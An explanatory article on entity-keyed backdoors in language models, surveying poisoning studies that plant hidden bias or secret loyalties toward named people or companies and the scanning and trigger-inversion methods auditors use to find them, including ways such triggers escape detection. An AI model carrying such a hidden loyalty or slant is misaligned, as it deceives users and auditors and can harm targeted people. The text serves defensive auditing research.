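# Can backdoor scanning recover a name that triggers hidden behavior in a language model?

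## What is an entity-keyed backdoor, and what does a scanner try to find?

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. The input feature that activates the behavior is called the trigger, and the behavior itself is called the payload. In an entity-keyed backdoor, the trigger is a person, an organization or a state, which the model may recognize by name, by description or by a sign of affiliation. A backdoor scanner checks whether a finished model has a backdoor. Some scanners also try to reconstruct the unknown trigger, a process called trigger inversion, by searching for inputs that produce the payload or another sign of a backdoor.

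A model with an entity-keyed backdoor might praise Halden Motors, a carmaker invented for this example, whenever a user names it. If a user asks for a comparison of three electric vans, one of them a Halden, the model favors the Halden. On recipes and tax questions it behaves like any other model. The company's name is the trigger and the praise is the payload. Attackers usually build such a model through data poisoning, which means slipping examples of the payload into the developer's training data. Here those examples would be ordinary questions about Halden with glowing answers, scattered among thousands of unrelated examples. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the payload, so if 90 out of 100 questions about Halden draw praise, the ASR is 90%. That figure means little without the same rate for an unpoisoned model, since chat models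 tend to be polite about companies anyway.

Most backdoor research has used stranger triggers than a company name. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that answers factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the user when the phrase "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question. A working backdoor of this kind has an attack success rate (ASR) near 100%, and the model still answers correctly about 88% of the time on prompts without the trigger. Users are unlikely to type that phrase by accident, but they often type the names of politicians and companies. The hidden behavior of an entity-keyed backdoor therefore appears in ordinary use, where somebody might notice it, but a filter that looks for strange strings would miss the trigger.

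Planting an entity-keyed backdoor takes little data. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) had one language model write questions about Joe Biden and a second model answer them under an extra instruction to be subtly more negative about him. They then trained a third model on the questions and slanted answers, without the instruction. With 52 examples, 0.1% of the training data, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 40%. With 520 examples targeting OpenAI, the share of negative answers about the company rose from 6% to 72%.

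### Two formal definitions

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study of backdoor scanning, define the trigger as a fixed string T. Write x for the input and y for the output. The model then follows one of two probability distributions over outputs:

> p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if T occurs in x
>
> p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) otherwise

For a semantic trigger, one that many different wordings can express, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda via AI?*, replace the string with a function. T(x) equals 1 when the concept is present in the input and 0 when it is absent. With M(x) for the model's answer and Y for the set of answers the attacker wants, a semantic backdoor exists if

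> P( M(x) ∈ Y | T(x) = 1 ) ≫ P( M(x) ∈ Y | T(x) = 0 )

The difference is larger in practice than it looks in the notation. A few lines of code can check whether a string occurs in a prompt, but deciding whether a prompt concerns Joe Biden takes a human reader or another model, and some cases will be borderline. The sign ≫ ("much greater than") also sets no threshold, so someone has to choose how large a gap counts.

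The semantic definition also does not require an attacker. Min and colleagues deliberately count a strong bias absorbed from lopsided training data as a semantic backdoor. We think this makes it too easy to claim a detection. A scanner that reports hostility toward a politician may have found a planted rule or merely the tone of newspapers in the training data, and the inequality holds in both cases. Min and colleagues' own planted example has a version of this problem. They trained four models on 100 hostile question-and-answer pairs about a public figure and 100 mixed pairs on other subjects. Afterwards, 88% of one model's answers about the figure were negative, while 71% of its answers to control questions were positive. This compares two sets of questions put to the same trained model, so it cannot separate the planted hostility from any bias the model already had about him.

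Real test cases fall between the two definitions. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models. In some, the trigger is the word "pls". In others, the training prompts contain variants such as "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", and the test uses "Joe Biden", a string that never appeared in training. Another group has no inserted marker, and the payload appears whenever the conversation turns to a chosen famous person. In one example, the model answers a question about Tesla's reliance on gigafactories by attacking the company's owner, who isn't named in the prompt.

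### Three roles for a name

In its simplest role, as in the Halden example, the name appears in the prompt and acts as the trigger. One earlier case is "model spinning", in which a model slants its output whenever a chosen name comes up.

A name can also matter as an affiliation of the user or of the organization deploying the model. The user's question may then contain no name, and the model gets the affiliation from the surrounding context, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer puts before every conversation). *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents with roughly this type of trigger. The agent carried out a hidden task when one field of the system prompt gave the user's location as Reykjavik or put the user's internet address in a particular range. In other versions, the trigger was the language or formality of the user's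 request. None of these triggers was an employer or a ministry, but a system prompt field that can hold a city can also hold either of those. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) discusses backdoors that the speaker activates, and cites earlier triggers made up of several short strings spread over a conversation.

The name may instead belong to the principal, the actor whose interests the model advances, while something else serves as the trigger. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions favor such an actor and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. Grok 4, a deployed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a rough and possibly innocent example. In July 2025, users saw it consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behavior unintended, according to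 *a research agenda for secret loyalties*. The kind of question triggered the behavior, and the question did not have to mention Musk.

Trigger inversion searches for inputs, so it can directly find a name only when the trigger is the name itself or an affiliation. If the name identifies only the principal, the party the model secretly serves, even a perfect inversion returns something else, and the analyst has to work out from the model's answers who benefits. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes that a model which judges for itself when to act may have no fixed input pattern to reconstruct. Secret loyalties vary in how broadly they activate and how freely the model chooses its actions, and this difficulty applies to those that activate broadly.

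The same person can be both the principal and part of the activation condition, the full set of circumstances under which the hidden behavior appears. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme and harmful acts that would favor one politician, the principal. The models do so only when the user expresses extreme views that, if acted on, would help that politician, and they learned to refuse when similar views would help a different one.

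### A recent demonstration

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, asked how far an attacker who builds the model could push such a bias, with no limit on how much of the training data they poison. They worked mainly with Llama-2-7b-chat, an older open model from Meta, and three topics: Joe Biden, OpenAI and abortion. They varied the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data from 5% to 100%.

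Three of their attacks used the topic itself as the trigger. The first was the virtual prompt injection of Yan and colleagues, which used slanted answers from GPT-4. The second was plain fine-tuning on slanted answers from Llama itself, and the third was preference training, which rewards the model for choosing the slanted answer over its normal one. Two other attacks, CBA and EmbedX, also required trigger words such as "truck" or "honestly" in the prompt. A separate model, GPT-5-nano, scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to 0 to 1. The unpoisoned model scored 0.13. To check whether the attacks harmed the model's other abilities, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which the unpoisoned model scored 0.46.

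The results for negative bias about Biden were as follows, each range covering the four poisoning levels:

| Attack | Trigger | Negativity (unpoisoned: 0.13) | MMLU (unpoisoned: 0.46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | 0.39–0.45 | 0.46 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Topic | 0.11–0.44 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Preference training | Topic | 0.32–0.61 | 0.19–0.41 |
| CBA | Topic plus several trigger words | 0.10–0.33 | 0.44 |
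| EmbedX | Topic plus a trigger word | 0.22 | 0.40–0.45 |

The table's convincing results are for virtual prompt injection, which roughly tripled negativity at every poisoning level without lowering the MMLU score. With OpenAI as the target, it scored slightly higher, at 0.47 to 0.51. The highest score in the table, 0.61 for preference training, does little to recommend that method because the model's MMLU score fell to 0.21, below chance on four-option questions. Plain fine-tuning had no measurable effect until every training example was poisoned.

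The attacks produced little bias in favor of a target, and none brought the negativity score below 0.10. Das and colleagues think the model was already so positive that it had little room to become more so. They also found that it initially gave the positive training answers a lower probability than the negative ones. The scale probably contributes too, because it runs from no negativity to extreme negativity, so neutral and gushing answers can both score near zero. For the Halden example, this means that a planted habit of praise is harder to install and document than a planted habit of criticism.

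Our larger reservation is that, although the study shows builders can make a model hostile toward Biden, it does not show how far that hostility spreads to other topics. The negativity scores come only from prompts about the target topic, and MMLU does not measure tone. The uncertainty is greatest at 100% poisoning, where the training data contain no ordinary examples. Yan and colleagues did build a check for this, using matched questions on neighboring topics.

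### What counts as finding it

Claims that a method "detects" a backdoor can mean any of four things:

1. **Flagging the model.** The scanner reports that the model has a backdoor and names no trigger.
2. **Finding any working trigger.** The scanner produces some input on which the payload appears, whether or not the attacker planted that input.
3. **Class-level recovery.** The scanner finds the kind of entity that acts as trigger, such as US presidents or carmakers, without identifying the planted one.
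4. **Exact recovery.** The scanner identifies the planted entity.

When a trigger is a rare string, finding any string that activates the backdoor is nearly as useful as finding the exact one. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models backdoored with a five-token trigger on random pieces of it (a token is the word or word fragment that a model processes as a unit). In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger produced the payload about half the time. They conclude that a practical scanner doesn't need to recover the exact sequence, because part of it is enough to reveal the backdoor.

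That reasoning only partly applies to names. A fragment that works half the time is enough reason not to deploy a model, but it may not reveal whom the attacker was targeting. The fragment may also be unrelated to the name. If the payload is compliance with harmful requests, a generic jailbreak string, which breaks down a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor, will produce it too. Such a string is an unintended trigger. Hughes and colleagues therefore count a search as successful only if the input it finds matches the planted trigger. For an entity, though, a search should count as successful if it identifies the right person, even under a different name, such as "President Biden" where the attacker wrote "POTUS Joe".

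Sometimes much of what a model learns is the class the name belongs to. Lamerton and Roger trained one version of their model without any examples of refusing to favor other politicians. It produced the payload in 19% of conversations where a different politician, usually one of a similar political type, stood to gain. The rate was at most 1% for the versions trained with such examples. The planted politician still drew the payload in 77% of conversations, so a comparison across names would probably rank that politician first. But the 19% is an average over politicians who resemble the planted one to different degrees, and the rate for the most similar could be close to 77%.

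### What a scanner has to work with

Scanners differ in their access to the suspect model. With text access, the auditor can only send prompts and read answers. With output probabilities, the auditor can also see how likely other answers were, so a shift toward praise can show up before it changes any sampled text. With the weights, the numbers that training sets inside the model, the auditor can also follow the internal computation. It matters as much whether the auditor knows the payload and has a clean reference model, ideally the same model without the poison.

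| Study | Access | Knowledge of the payload | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights | None | None |
| Hughes and colleagues | Weights | Yes | None |
| Min and colleagues | Text | None | Other companies' models, not known to be clean |
| Lamerton and Roger | Text | Five levels of briefing, from almost nothing to everything | The original models, as a baseline for the experiment |

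An auditor who knows the payload can score a name by putting it in the prompt and counting how often the payload follows. Without that knowledge, the auditor has to rely on indirect signs, such as suspiciously similar answers.

Two defenses that Das and colleagues tried on their models show the value of a clean reference. CleanGen compares the suspect model's word choices with those of a clean model and replaces the ones that look wrong. It reduced the negativity about Biden under virtual prompt injection to between 0.11 and 0.12. CROW, which retrains the suspect model without a reference, left it between 0.39 and 0.67. Neither defense identifies the trigger name. Hughes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume a clean reference, since someone auditing a model from a public repository usually has neither its training data nor an unpoisoned version. Lacking a reference is a bigger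 problem for names than for rare strings, because any model's output will show some sentiment toward Joe Biden before poisoning, and the auditor has to know what it was.

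## How many names and phrasings would a search have to cover?

A search through arbitrary token strings has far more candidates than a search through names. If the model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a one-token trigger has 128,000 possible values and a three-token trigger has 128,000³, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. A five-token trigger, like the one Bullwinkel and colleagues planted, has about 3 × 10²⁵. A scanner that tried a million strings a second would need 66 years to try every three-token string.

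Practical scanners take shortcuts to avoid testing every possible string. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of strings of k tokens at about 30,000^k, or 27 trillion for three tokens, and describes a program that builds the string one token at a time. The program scores each token alone, keeps the best 20, combines each of those with every other token in every order, and keeps the best 20 again. By our count, that means scoring about 5 million strings for a three-token trigger. The shortcut depends on part of the trigger having some effect by itself, as it did in the paper's test. The test used five copies of a small model, poisoned to call negative film reviews positive when the phrase "Tell me seriously." appeared. The single token "seriously" ranked among the top five candidates for all five copies.

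A list of 100,000 names is shorter than the assumed vocabulary, so an auditor could test every name on it in fewer trials than testing every token would take.

### Counting the names

It is hard to say how long a complete list would be. Wikidata, a public database edited by volunteers, has an entry for each person, organization or thing it covers. In UMBC's *Exploring Wikidata Through Queries*, university course notes from fall 2022, a query for humans returned 10,298,074 entries. The dataset in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) had only 6,505,428, so it evidently left out many people.

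Company registers contain more names. OpenSanctions, a firm that combines sanctions lists and official registers, had 37.0 million companies, 35.6 million people and 7,312 public bodies in its full collection in January 2026. These totals reflect which registers the firm could get more than how many companies, people and public bodies exist. One Russian register supplies over 23 million entries, while the collection has no general company register for the United States or China. The collection also contains duplicates. Even with this many entries, there are about 29 million possible three-token strings for each person or company in the collection.

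A language model would have learned nothing about most of these names. If an attacker chose a plumbing firm that appears nowhere in the training data, the backdoor would probably behave much like one with a rare-string trigger, because the model would have no information beyond the string itself. Entity-keyed backdoors are a separate problem only when the model has already learned something about the named entity.

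Shorter lists exist for some of them. OpenSanctions' *Politically Exposed Persons Datasets* contained 729,606 people in November 2026, mostly current or former holders of public office. This is still a broad definition of prominence, since the sources include tens of thousands of French mayors and Spanish councillors. The collection's United Nations list of heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers has 1,079 entries, though some may be offices rather than people.

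For organizations, *The LEI in Numbers* (Kech, 2026) reports over 3.1 million active Legal Entity Identifiers, codes that identify organizations in financial transactions. About 6,800 belong to government entities and 84 to international organizations. An auditor interested in large firms could search only the 500 largest. Executives at AI companies would have to be listed by hand, but 20 people at each of ten companies would make only 200 names.

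### One entity, many inputs

Each name on such a list can enter a prompt in many forms. Users shorten names, so "Halden Motors" may appear as "Halden" or as its stock symbol. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, might also split the full name into three or four pieces. A search that builds strings token by token has to assemble those pieces in the right order.

Wikidata records some of this variety. An entry can have one label, or main name, in each language and any number of aliases (Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão, 2026, *SQuIREL*). An entity with labels in ten languages and three aliases in each would therefore have up to 40 different strings.

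Wikidata's coverage is uneven, however. Nwachukwu and colleagues scored its entries on six measures of depth, one of which covers labels, descriptions and aliases across languages. Among the oil paintings they examined, 48% of the Brazilian ones fell into a group with basic entries, compared with none of the French ones. They studied paintings and writers, not politicians, but politicians' entries could easily have a similar gap. A search that took its phrasings from Wikidata might then test more phrasings for a French minister than for a Brazilian one.

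Names from other scripts add more spellings. English-language writers use Zelensky, Zelenskyy and Zelenskiy for the same president, and a user may type the name in Cyrillic. Titles can also refer to different people over time, so a model whose training data ended before an election may associate "the president" with the previous officeholder.

Descriptions are the hardest to list. A user can refer to Halden Motors as "the carmaker that recalled all its vans last winter", and nobody catalogs such phrases. In the example from Hughes and colleagues, a question about gigafactories was enough to trigger an attack on Tesla's owner. Affiliation cues can be equally indirect. If a system prompt includes the user's email address, its domain may identify the employer even though the conversation never mentions it.

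The number of these forms an auditor needs to test depends on what the model has learned. If it has learned one particular string, it may not respond to the others, so the sweep has to include that string. A model that has learned to recognize the entity should react to any form it associates with that entity, so testing one common name might cover most of the rest. Affiliation is an exception, because a backdoor that favors Halden's employees may not activate when a stranger asks about Halden's vans. The auditor therefore has to test the company both as a subject of conversation and as the user's employer.

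One string can also refer to several entities. Wikidata has two entries labeled "Elvis Presley", one for the singer and one for an album. If a sweep gets a strong reaction to a common personal name, the auditor still has to work out which person the model associates with it.

### What a sweep costs

A candidate sweep tests a prepared list of names one by one and compares the model's behavior across them. The number of completions, or answers from the model, is

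> completions = names × contexts × samples

A context is a prompt into which the auditor inserts the name, such as a request to compare products or summarize the news. Samples are repeated completions of the same prompt, which differ because the model's output is partly random. With 100,000 names, 20 contexts and 5 samples of each prompt, the sweep takes 10 million completions. At an assumed speed of 100 completions a second, it would finish in about 28 hours.

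Testing several forms of each name multiplies the number of completions needed. Testing Halden under four names, three foreign spellings, three descriptions and two affiliation cues means testing 12 forms. Doing the same for all 100,000 entities would take 120 million completions, or about two weeks at the same speed.

We calculated the figures in the table for the lists above, using one form of each name and 100 completions per name. The sizes of the first two lists are assumptions.

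| List | Names | Completions |
|---|---|---|
| AI company executives | 200 | 20,000 |
| Largest companies | 500 | 50,000 |
| Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers | 1,079 | 107,900 |
| Government entities with an identifier | 6,800 | 680,000 |
| People in OpenSanctions' public-office collection | 729,606 | 73 million |
| Organizations with an active identifier | 3.1 million | 310 million |
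| People in Wikidata (2022 query) | 10.3 million | 1.03 billion |
| Companies in OpenSanctions' full collection | 37.0 million | 3.7 billion |

For lists of a few hundred or a few thousand names, the auditor can run many more completions per name. Ten million completions would allow more than 9,000 for every entry on the United Nations list, which would help if the payload were rare or appeared only in certain contexts. Most auditors could not run 100 completions per name on the longest lists. Those lists also produce more names that stand out by chance, so each finding needs stronger evidence.

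An auditor who knows the payload and can read the model's output probabilities may not need five answers to each prompt. Searching 100,000 names would then take 2 million evaluations instead of 10 million completions.

### Testing many names in one prompt

An auditor could test names in groups and then test individual names only from groups that trigger the payload. Laboratories sometimes screen blood this way, mixing samples from many people and retesting them individually only if the mixture is positive. With 50 names to a prompt, 100,000 names make 2,000 groups, and testing each group 5 times in each of 20 contexts takes 200,000 completions. If one group triggers the payload, testing its 50 names separately takes another 5,000. The total of 205,000 is about 2% of the 10 million completions needed to test every name separately.

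False alarms reduce the saving slightly. If 1% of the groups without the trigger also looked suspicious, the auditor would have to split up and test about 20 more groups, which would take another 100,000 completions.

The best group size follows from a short calculation. With g names in each group and a single planted name, and leaving false alarms aside, the cost is

> completions = contexts × samples × (names / g + g)

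The first term in the brackets is the number of groups, and the second is the number of names to retest after a group tests positive. Larger groups reduce the first term and increase the second. Their sum is smallest when g is the square root of the number of names, or about 316 for 100,000 names. The whole search would then take about 63,000 completions.

We doubt that groups of this size would work, because the arithmetic assumes that the trigger still fires when other names surround it, and it might not. Poisoned training examples usually concern one entity, so a prompt with 316 names would look very different from the examples that taught the model the payload. Training may also have taught the model to refuse when other names come up, as in most versions of Lamerton and Roger's model, so a prompt that lists a whole parliament might produce the refusal instead of the payload.

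How well pooling works also depends on the payload. If the trigger makes the model insert a fault into computer code, the other names may not interfere much, because the auditor can look for the same fault whichever name caused it. Even if pooling reduced the ASR to 5%, the 100 completions for a group would contain an average of five faults. Praise is much harder to spot in a pool, because an answer about 50 carmakers may include only half a sentence about Halden, and the model will also praise other companies on the list.

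An auditor could check the assumption before relying on it by planting a known name in a test model and increasing the group size until the payload fades. It would also make sense to group similar names together, because a backdoor can also respond to entities that resemble the planted one. This would limit the positive results to a few groups, when they could otherwise be spread across many, and would identify the class of entity in the first round.

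Putting all the forms of a single name in one prompt seems safer to us. A prompt can introduce "Halden Motors, also known as Halden" and add the Cyrillic spelling without mentioning any other company. This could avoid much of the twelvefold increase in work, although affiliation cues would still need separate prompts.

### Listing the plausible principals

Some researchers who study secret loyalties think defenders have an advantage because only a limited number of actors are likely to try to make a model serve them, chiefly states, large companies, AI developers and powerful individuals. An auditor can list these actors and check whether the model favors each one, starting with those who would be most dangerous and most capable of carrying out the attack. No comparable list exists for arbitrary triggers, which could be any string or any feature of a conversation.

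We find this a persuasive reason to test the obvious names first, but a weaker reason to expect the search to take little compute. An auditor can check a suspected trigger with a known payload using only a few prompts. But to check whether a model is loyal to a government, the auditor has to test many situations in which loyalty would take different forms, and then distinguish loyalty from ordinary bias. If that takes 10,000 completions per candidate, checking the 1,079 entries on the United Nations list would take about 10.8 million, slightly more than the sweep of 100,000 names did.

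A more serious limit is that the trigger need not be the principal. An attacker who wants a model to serve Halden Motors can keep that loyalty dormant until somebody mentions an obscure nineteenth-century botanist. Nobody would put the botanist on a list of plausible principals, and almost any of the ten million people in Wikidata would work equally well as the trigger. The attacker could also use the name of an invented organization, which wouldn't appear in any register. Testing for loyalty to Halden will reveal such a backdoor only if the model shows some favoritism without the trigger.

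The argument also leaves out the people a backdoor is meant to harm. Joe Biden was the intended victim in several of the experiments described earlier. A list of actors able to poison a model would include many heads of government, but it would omit a local journalist one of them wanted to discredit. To cover possible victims, the auditor would again need lists like the one of 729,606 people in public office, and the journalist may not be on that list either.

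## How does trigger inversion work, and what goes wrong when the trigger is a name?

In trigger inversion, the auditor picks a suspected payload and uses an optimization program to construct an input that produces it. This doesn't require a list of names, so in principle it could find people no list would include, such as an obscure botanist or a local journalist. The technique comes from research on image classifiers and relies on assumptions that hold much better for images than for text.

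### The smallest change that flips an image

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) described a scanner for models that give each image one label from a fixed set, such as the type of a traffic sign. In most of the test models, the trigger was a small white square in the bottom right corner. These models gave any image with the square a label chosen by the attacker, whatever else the image showed.

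The scanner looks for the shortcut that such training creates. In a clean model, it takes a large change to make every traffic sign look like a stop sign. In a backdoored model, a change the size of the trigger is enough. The scanner therefore takes each label in turn and finds the smallest change that sends all images there:

> minimize over m and Δ: ℓ( y_t , f( A(x, m, Δ) ) ) + λ · |m|
>
> where A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

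Here x is a clean image, Δ is a pattern of colors, and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The pattern replaces the image where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0. The model f labels the altered image, and the loss ℓ is large if that label differs from the suspected target y_t. The last term adds up the mask's values, so a trigger that covers more of the image makes the total larger. The program adjusts the weight λ during the search to keep the trigger working on more than 99% of the images.

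After searching for a trigger for each label, the scanner compares the triggers' sizes. It measures how far each one lies from the median, in units of the typical distance, and flags a label if its trigger is more than two units below. On this measure, all six backdoored models in the study scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. However, in a model that recognized 1,283 faces, the scanner flagged 23 clean labels along with the poisoned one.

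The recovered triggers worked on at least 97.5% of images, but they did not always match the ones the attacker had planted. When the planted trigger was a white square, the recovered one appeared in the right corner with some pixels missing. In two models that other researchers had poisoned by a different method, the recovered triggers appeared elsewhere in the image and were about a sixth and an eleventh of the original size. Wang and colleagues could still use them to detect the backdoors.

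The shortcut idea sometimes fails even with images. In one case from *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse reconstructed a trigger that made the model label images "airplane", but the trigger itself looked like an airplane. The paper also shows a reconstructed trigger that almost always produced a label nobody had poisoned.

### Why text needs a different search

Neural Cleanse finds its triggers with gradients. A gradient measures how fast the loss would change if each number in the input rose slightly. A program can follow the gradient for pixels because their brightness can change in small steps, but tokens have no in-between values. If a tokenizer represents the word "way" as token 2126, there is no token 2126.3, and token 2127 may be an unrelated word.

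*PICCOLO*, a 2022 paper on a text scanner by Liu, Shen and colleagues, shows what happens when a program ignores this, using a model with the trigger word "immensity". A program can smoothly adjust embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model looks up for each token, so one remedy is to search among those. The search found an embedding that flipped all 20 test sentences to the target label. But it matched no real word, and the nearest one, "lankan", flipped only 25% of the sentences.

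A method called GBDA instead gives each position in the trigger a weighted mixture of all tokens, then picks the token with the most weight at each position. The tokenizer splits the trigger "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity", but GBDA produced "im", "van" and "duty". Those pieces flipped 70% of the sentences, and no other combination of its top candidates did better, so it missed the backdoor. GBDA adjusted each position independently and didn't require the pieces to form a word.

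PICCOLO mixes whole words. A table converts each word into its tokens, up to seven per word, so putting more weight on "immensity" raises the weight of all three of its tokens together. This helped considerably with long words. In one round of TrojAI, a backdoor-scanning competition, 357 models had triggers containing multi-token words. GBDA missed 197 of them, and PICCOLO detected 160 of those.

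This should help with names too, since tokenizers often split them, but PICCOLO's table contained 7,000 common words, which leaves out most surnames and company names. An auditor could probably fill the table with names instead, including "Halden Motors" as a single entry. But the search could then find only the names in the table, so the auditor would again need a complete list.

PICCOLO also looks for likely trigger words rather than the exact trigger. It produces a handful of candidates and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It trains a simple classifier to detect a given word from the model's internal activations, then measures how closely the features the classifier uses match those that drive the model's own decision. A close match counts as evidence of a backdoor. The threshold is based on the strongest match that any word shows in a clean model. If some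 famous names already produce strong matches in clean models, the threshold has to be set above those matches, and a planted name might fall below it.

### Swapping one token at a time

Greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which researchers introduced in 2023 to find jailbreak strings, always works with real tokens. The auditor first writes down a specific output, such as the opening words of a hostile answer. The loss is low when the model gives that output a high probability. The program starts from an arbitrary string of fixed length and repeats three steps:

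1. For each position, it estimates how the loss would change if any other token in the vocabulary stood there.
2. It keeps the most promising tokens for each position and draws a random batch of single swaps from them.
3. It runs the model on every string in the batch and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss.

The estimate in the first step uses the gradient in a way that avoids fractional tokens:

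> estimated change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∇L

Here e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the current token and its possible replacement, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. One gradient calculation gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The estimate is rough because it assumes the loss changes linearly between two embeddings that may be far apart, so the third step computes the actual loss.

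When a name has several tokens, GCG can add only one of them at a time. If "Halden" consists of "Hal" and "den", the search will keep "Hal" only if it already lowers the loss more than the other swaps in the batch do. The search can also end on a different string, because many nonsense strings may produce the hostile opening and GCG does not favor a politician's name over any of them.

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a public competition, measured how much this freedom matters. Participants received poisoned language models and the malicious strings the models could generate, and had to reconstruct the triggers. The organizers scored the submitted triggers on how often they produced the strings (success rate) and how closely they resembled the planted triggers (recall). *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), an analysis of the competition, concludes that high recall was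 much harder to achieve than a high success rate. Participants found unintended triggers and had trouble telling them from the planted ones.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) reports a best recall of about 0.17, only slightly above the 0.14 for random guesses, which score above zero because short strings overlap by accident. A baseline method called PEZ scored 0.105, worse than guessing. According to *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025), one reason planted triggers are hard to pick out is that some have only a weak effect on the model's output probabilities, so harmless strings can look more suspicious.

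An auditor looking for an entity has one advantage over the competitors. If a search returned a thousand working strings, including "Joe Biden", the auditor could discard the nonsense and investigate the name, but this only helps if the search finds it.

### One greedy search, step by step

The program that Li and colleagues tested in 2025 builds the trigger from a single token upward. In one of their film-review models, the attack had added the phrase "Tell me seriously." to 0.5% of the negative training reviews and relabeled them as positive. The auditor had 50 clean reviews of each kind and knew that the only possible answers were "positive" and "negative". The search for a trigger that produces "positive" went like this:

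1. The program asked the original model, before any fine-tuning, to rate single tokens. It removed the 3,088 tokens that this model called positive with a probability above 0.8, and applied a similar filter to negative words.
2. It inserted each remaining token after the negative reviews and scored the result. "Seriously" came fifth, behind "blast", the Romanian word "sănătos" ("healthy"), "giving" and "it".
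3. It extended the 20 best tokens to pairs. "Tell seriously" came eighth. The top pair was "Overall blast".
4. It extended the 20 best pairs to triples. "Tell me seriously" came second, behind "Overall some treat".

In each round, the program looks for the candidate with the lowest score, which is the sum of two parts. The first is the average of p(negative) − p(positive) over the negative reviews, which is 1 if the model remains certain that they are negative and −1 if it has become certain that they are positive. The second is a penalty for candidates that produce internal activations resembling those of genuinely positive reviews.

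The search succeeded because every part of the trigger stayed among the best 20. With a pool of only five, "Tell seriously" would have dropped out in the third step, and the program would have needed some other pair to reach the full phrase. This method would work well for a famous surname that forms a single token. It might not work well for "Halden", because "Hal" alone could refer to many things and may have no effect on the model.

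Near misses can also be more misleading when the trigger is a name. In another of the five models, the top three triples were "Tell me seriously", "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously", and an auditor would learn much the same from any of them. A search that returned "Halden Cars" would be equally useful. But a search that confused "Kim Jong Il" with "Kim Jong Un", which also differ by only one word, would identify the wrong person.

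### Words that work in every model

That search first blacklisted, or excluded, words that push the model toward the payload even without a backdoor. Neural Cleanse could mostly skip this step because natural changes to an image usually have to be large to have that effect. In text the change can be as small as one word, since adding "magnificent" to a hostile review moves any sentiment classifier toward "positive".

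In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how badly a search does without such a filter. In a poisoned film-review model, they ranked all single tokens by the first part of the score alone. The top tokens were words such as "Effective" and "adept", and "seriously" came 830th. Among triples, the full trigger ranked 1,892nd. It worked almost perfectly, averaging −0.988, but the top triple, "rolls deeply eficient" (the last word is a fragment in the tokenizer's vocabulary), reached −0.999. The best triple in a clean model reached −0.997, so the strength of the effect did not distinguish the poisoned model from the clean one either.

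It is hard to choose the threshold for a fixed blacklist. At a threshold of 0.85, the filter in the 2025 study removed 1,789 positive tokens, and at 0.65 it removed 10,148, about a third of the vocabulary. If the auditor doesn't have the original model and uses the poisoned one to score tokens, the filter can remove the trigger itself. The poisoned film-review model rated the trigger "seriously" alone as positive with a probability of at least 0.98, so most thresholds would have removed it.

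CSO-LLM replaces the fixed list with a penalty:

> J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z)

M(z) is the first part of the score for candidate z. C(z) compares two directions inside the model, the change in activations when the candidate is added to a negative review and the difference in activations between negative and positive reviews. C(z) is near 1 if the directions agree, near 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they oppose each other. The penalty therefore applies to words that make a negative review resemble a positive one, but not to a trigger that changes the answer in some other way.

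| Token | M | C | Rank by M alone | Rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 1 | 2,354 |
| MUST | 0.422 | 0.213 | 5 | 724 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 830 | 2 |

The published numbers do not fully explain the published ranks. With the weight of 50 the researchers used here, "MUST" has a better total than "infectious" but ranks below it. Still, a discrepancy of that size is far too small to explain the rise of "seriously".

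Names are a problem for both kinds of filter because a model has associations with them before anyone poisons it. In one of the CSO-LLM test sets, the model sorted questions into seven topics, and the backdoor made it answer "politics" whenever the rare token "mb" appeared. Nobody in the study tried a name, but if the trigger had been "Biden", a clean model would probably also have moved toward "politics" when that name appeared, and its activations would have shifted the way they do for real political questions. The penalty would therefore have pushed "Biden" down the ranking.

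The same problem can arise when the hidden behavior is hostility. In any model, a search for inputs that produce hostile answers will find the names of dictators and convicted fraudsters. An auditor who excludes every name that draws criticism from a clean model may also exclude a controversial politician whom the attacker wanted to smear. With a looser filter, the politician stays in the search but may rank below hundreds of people with worse reputations.

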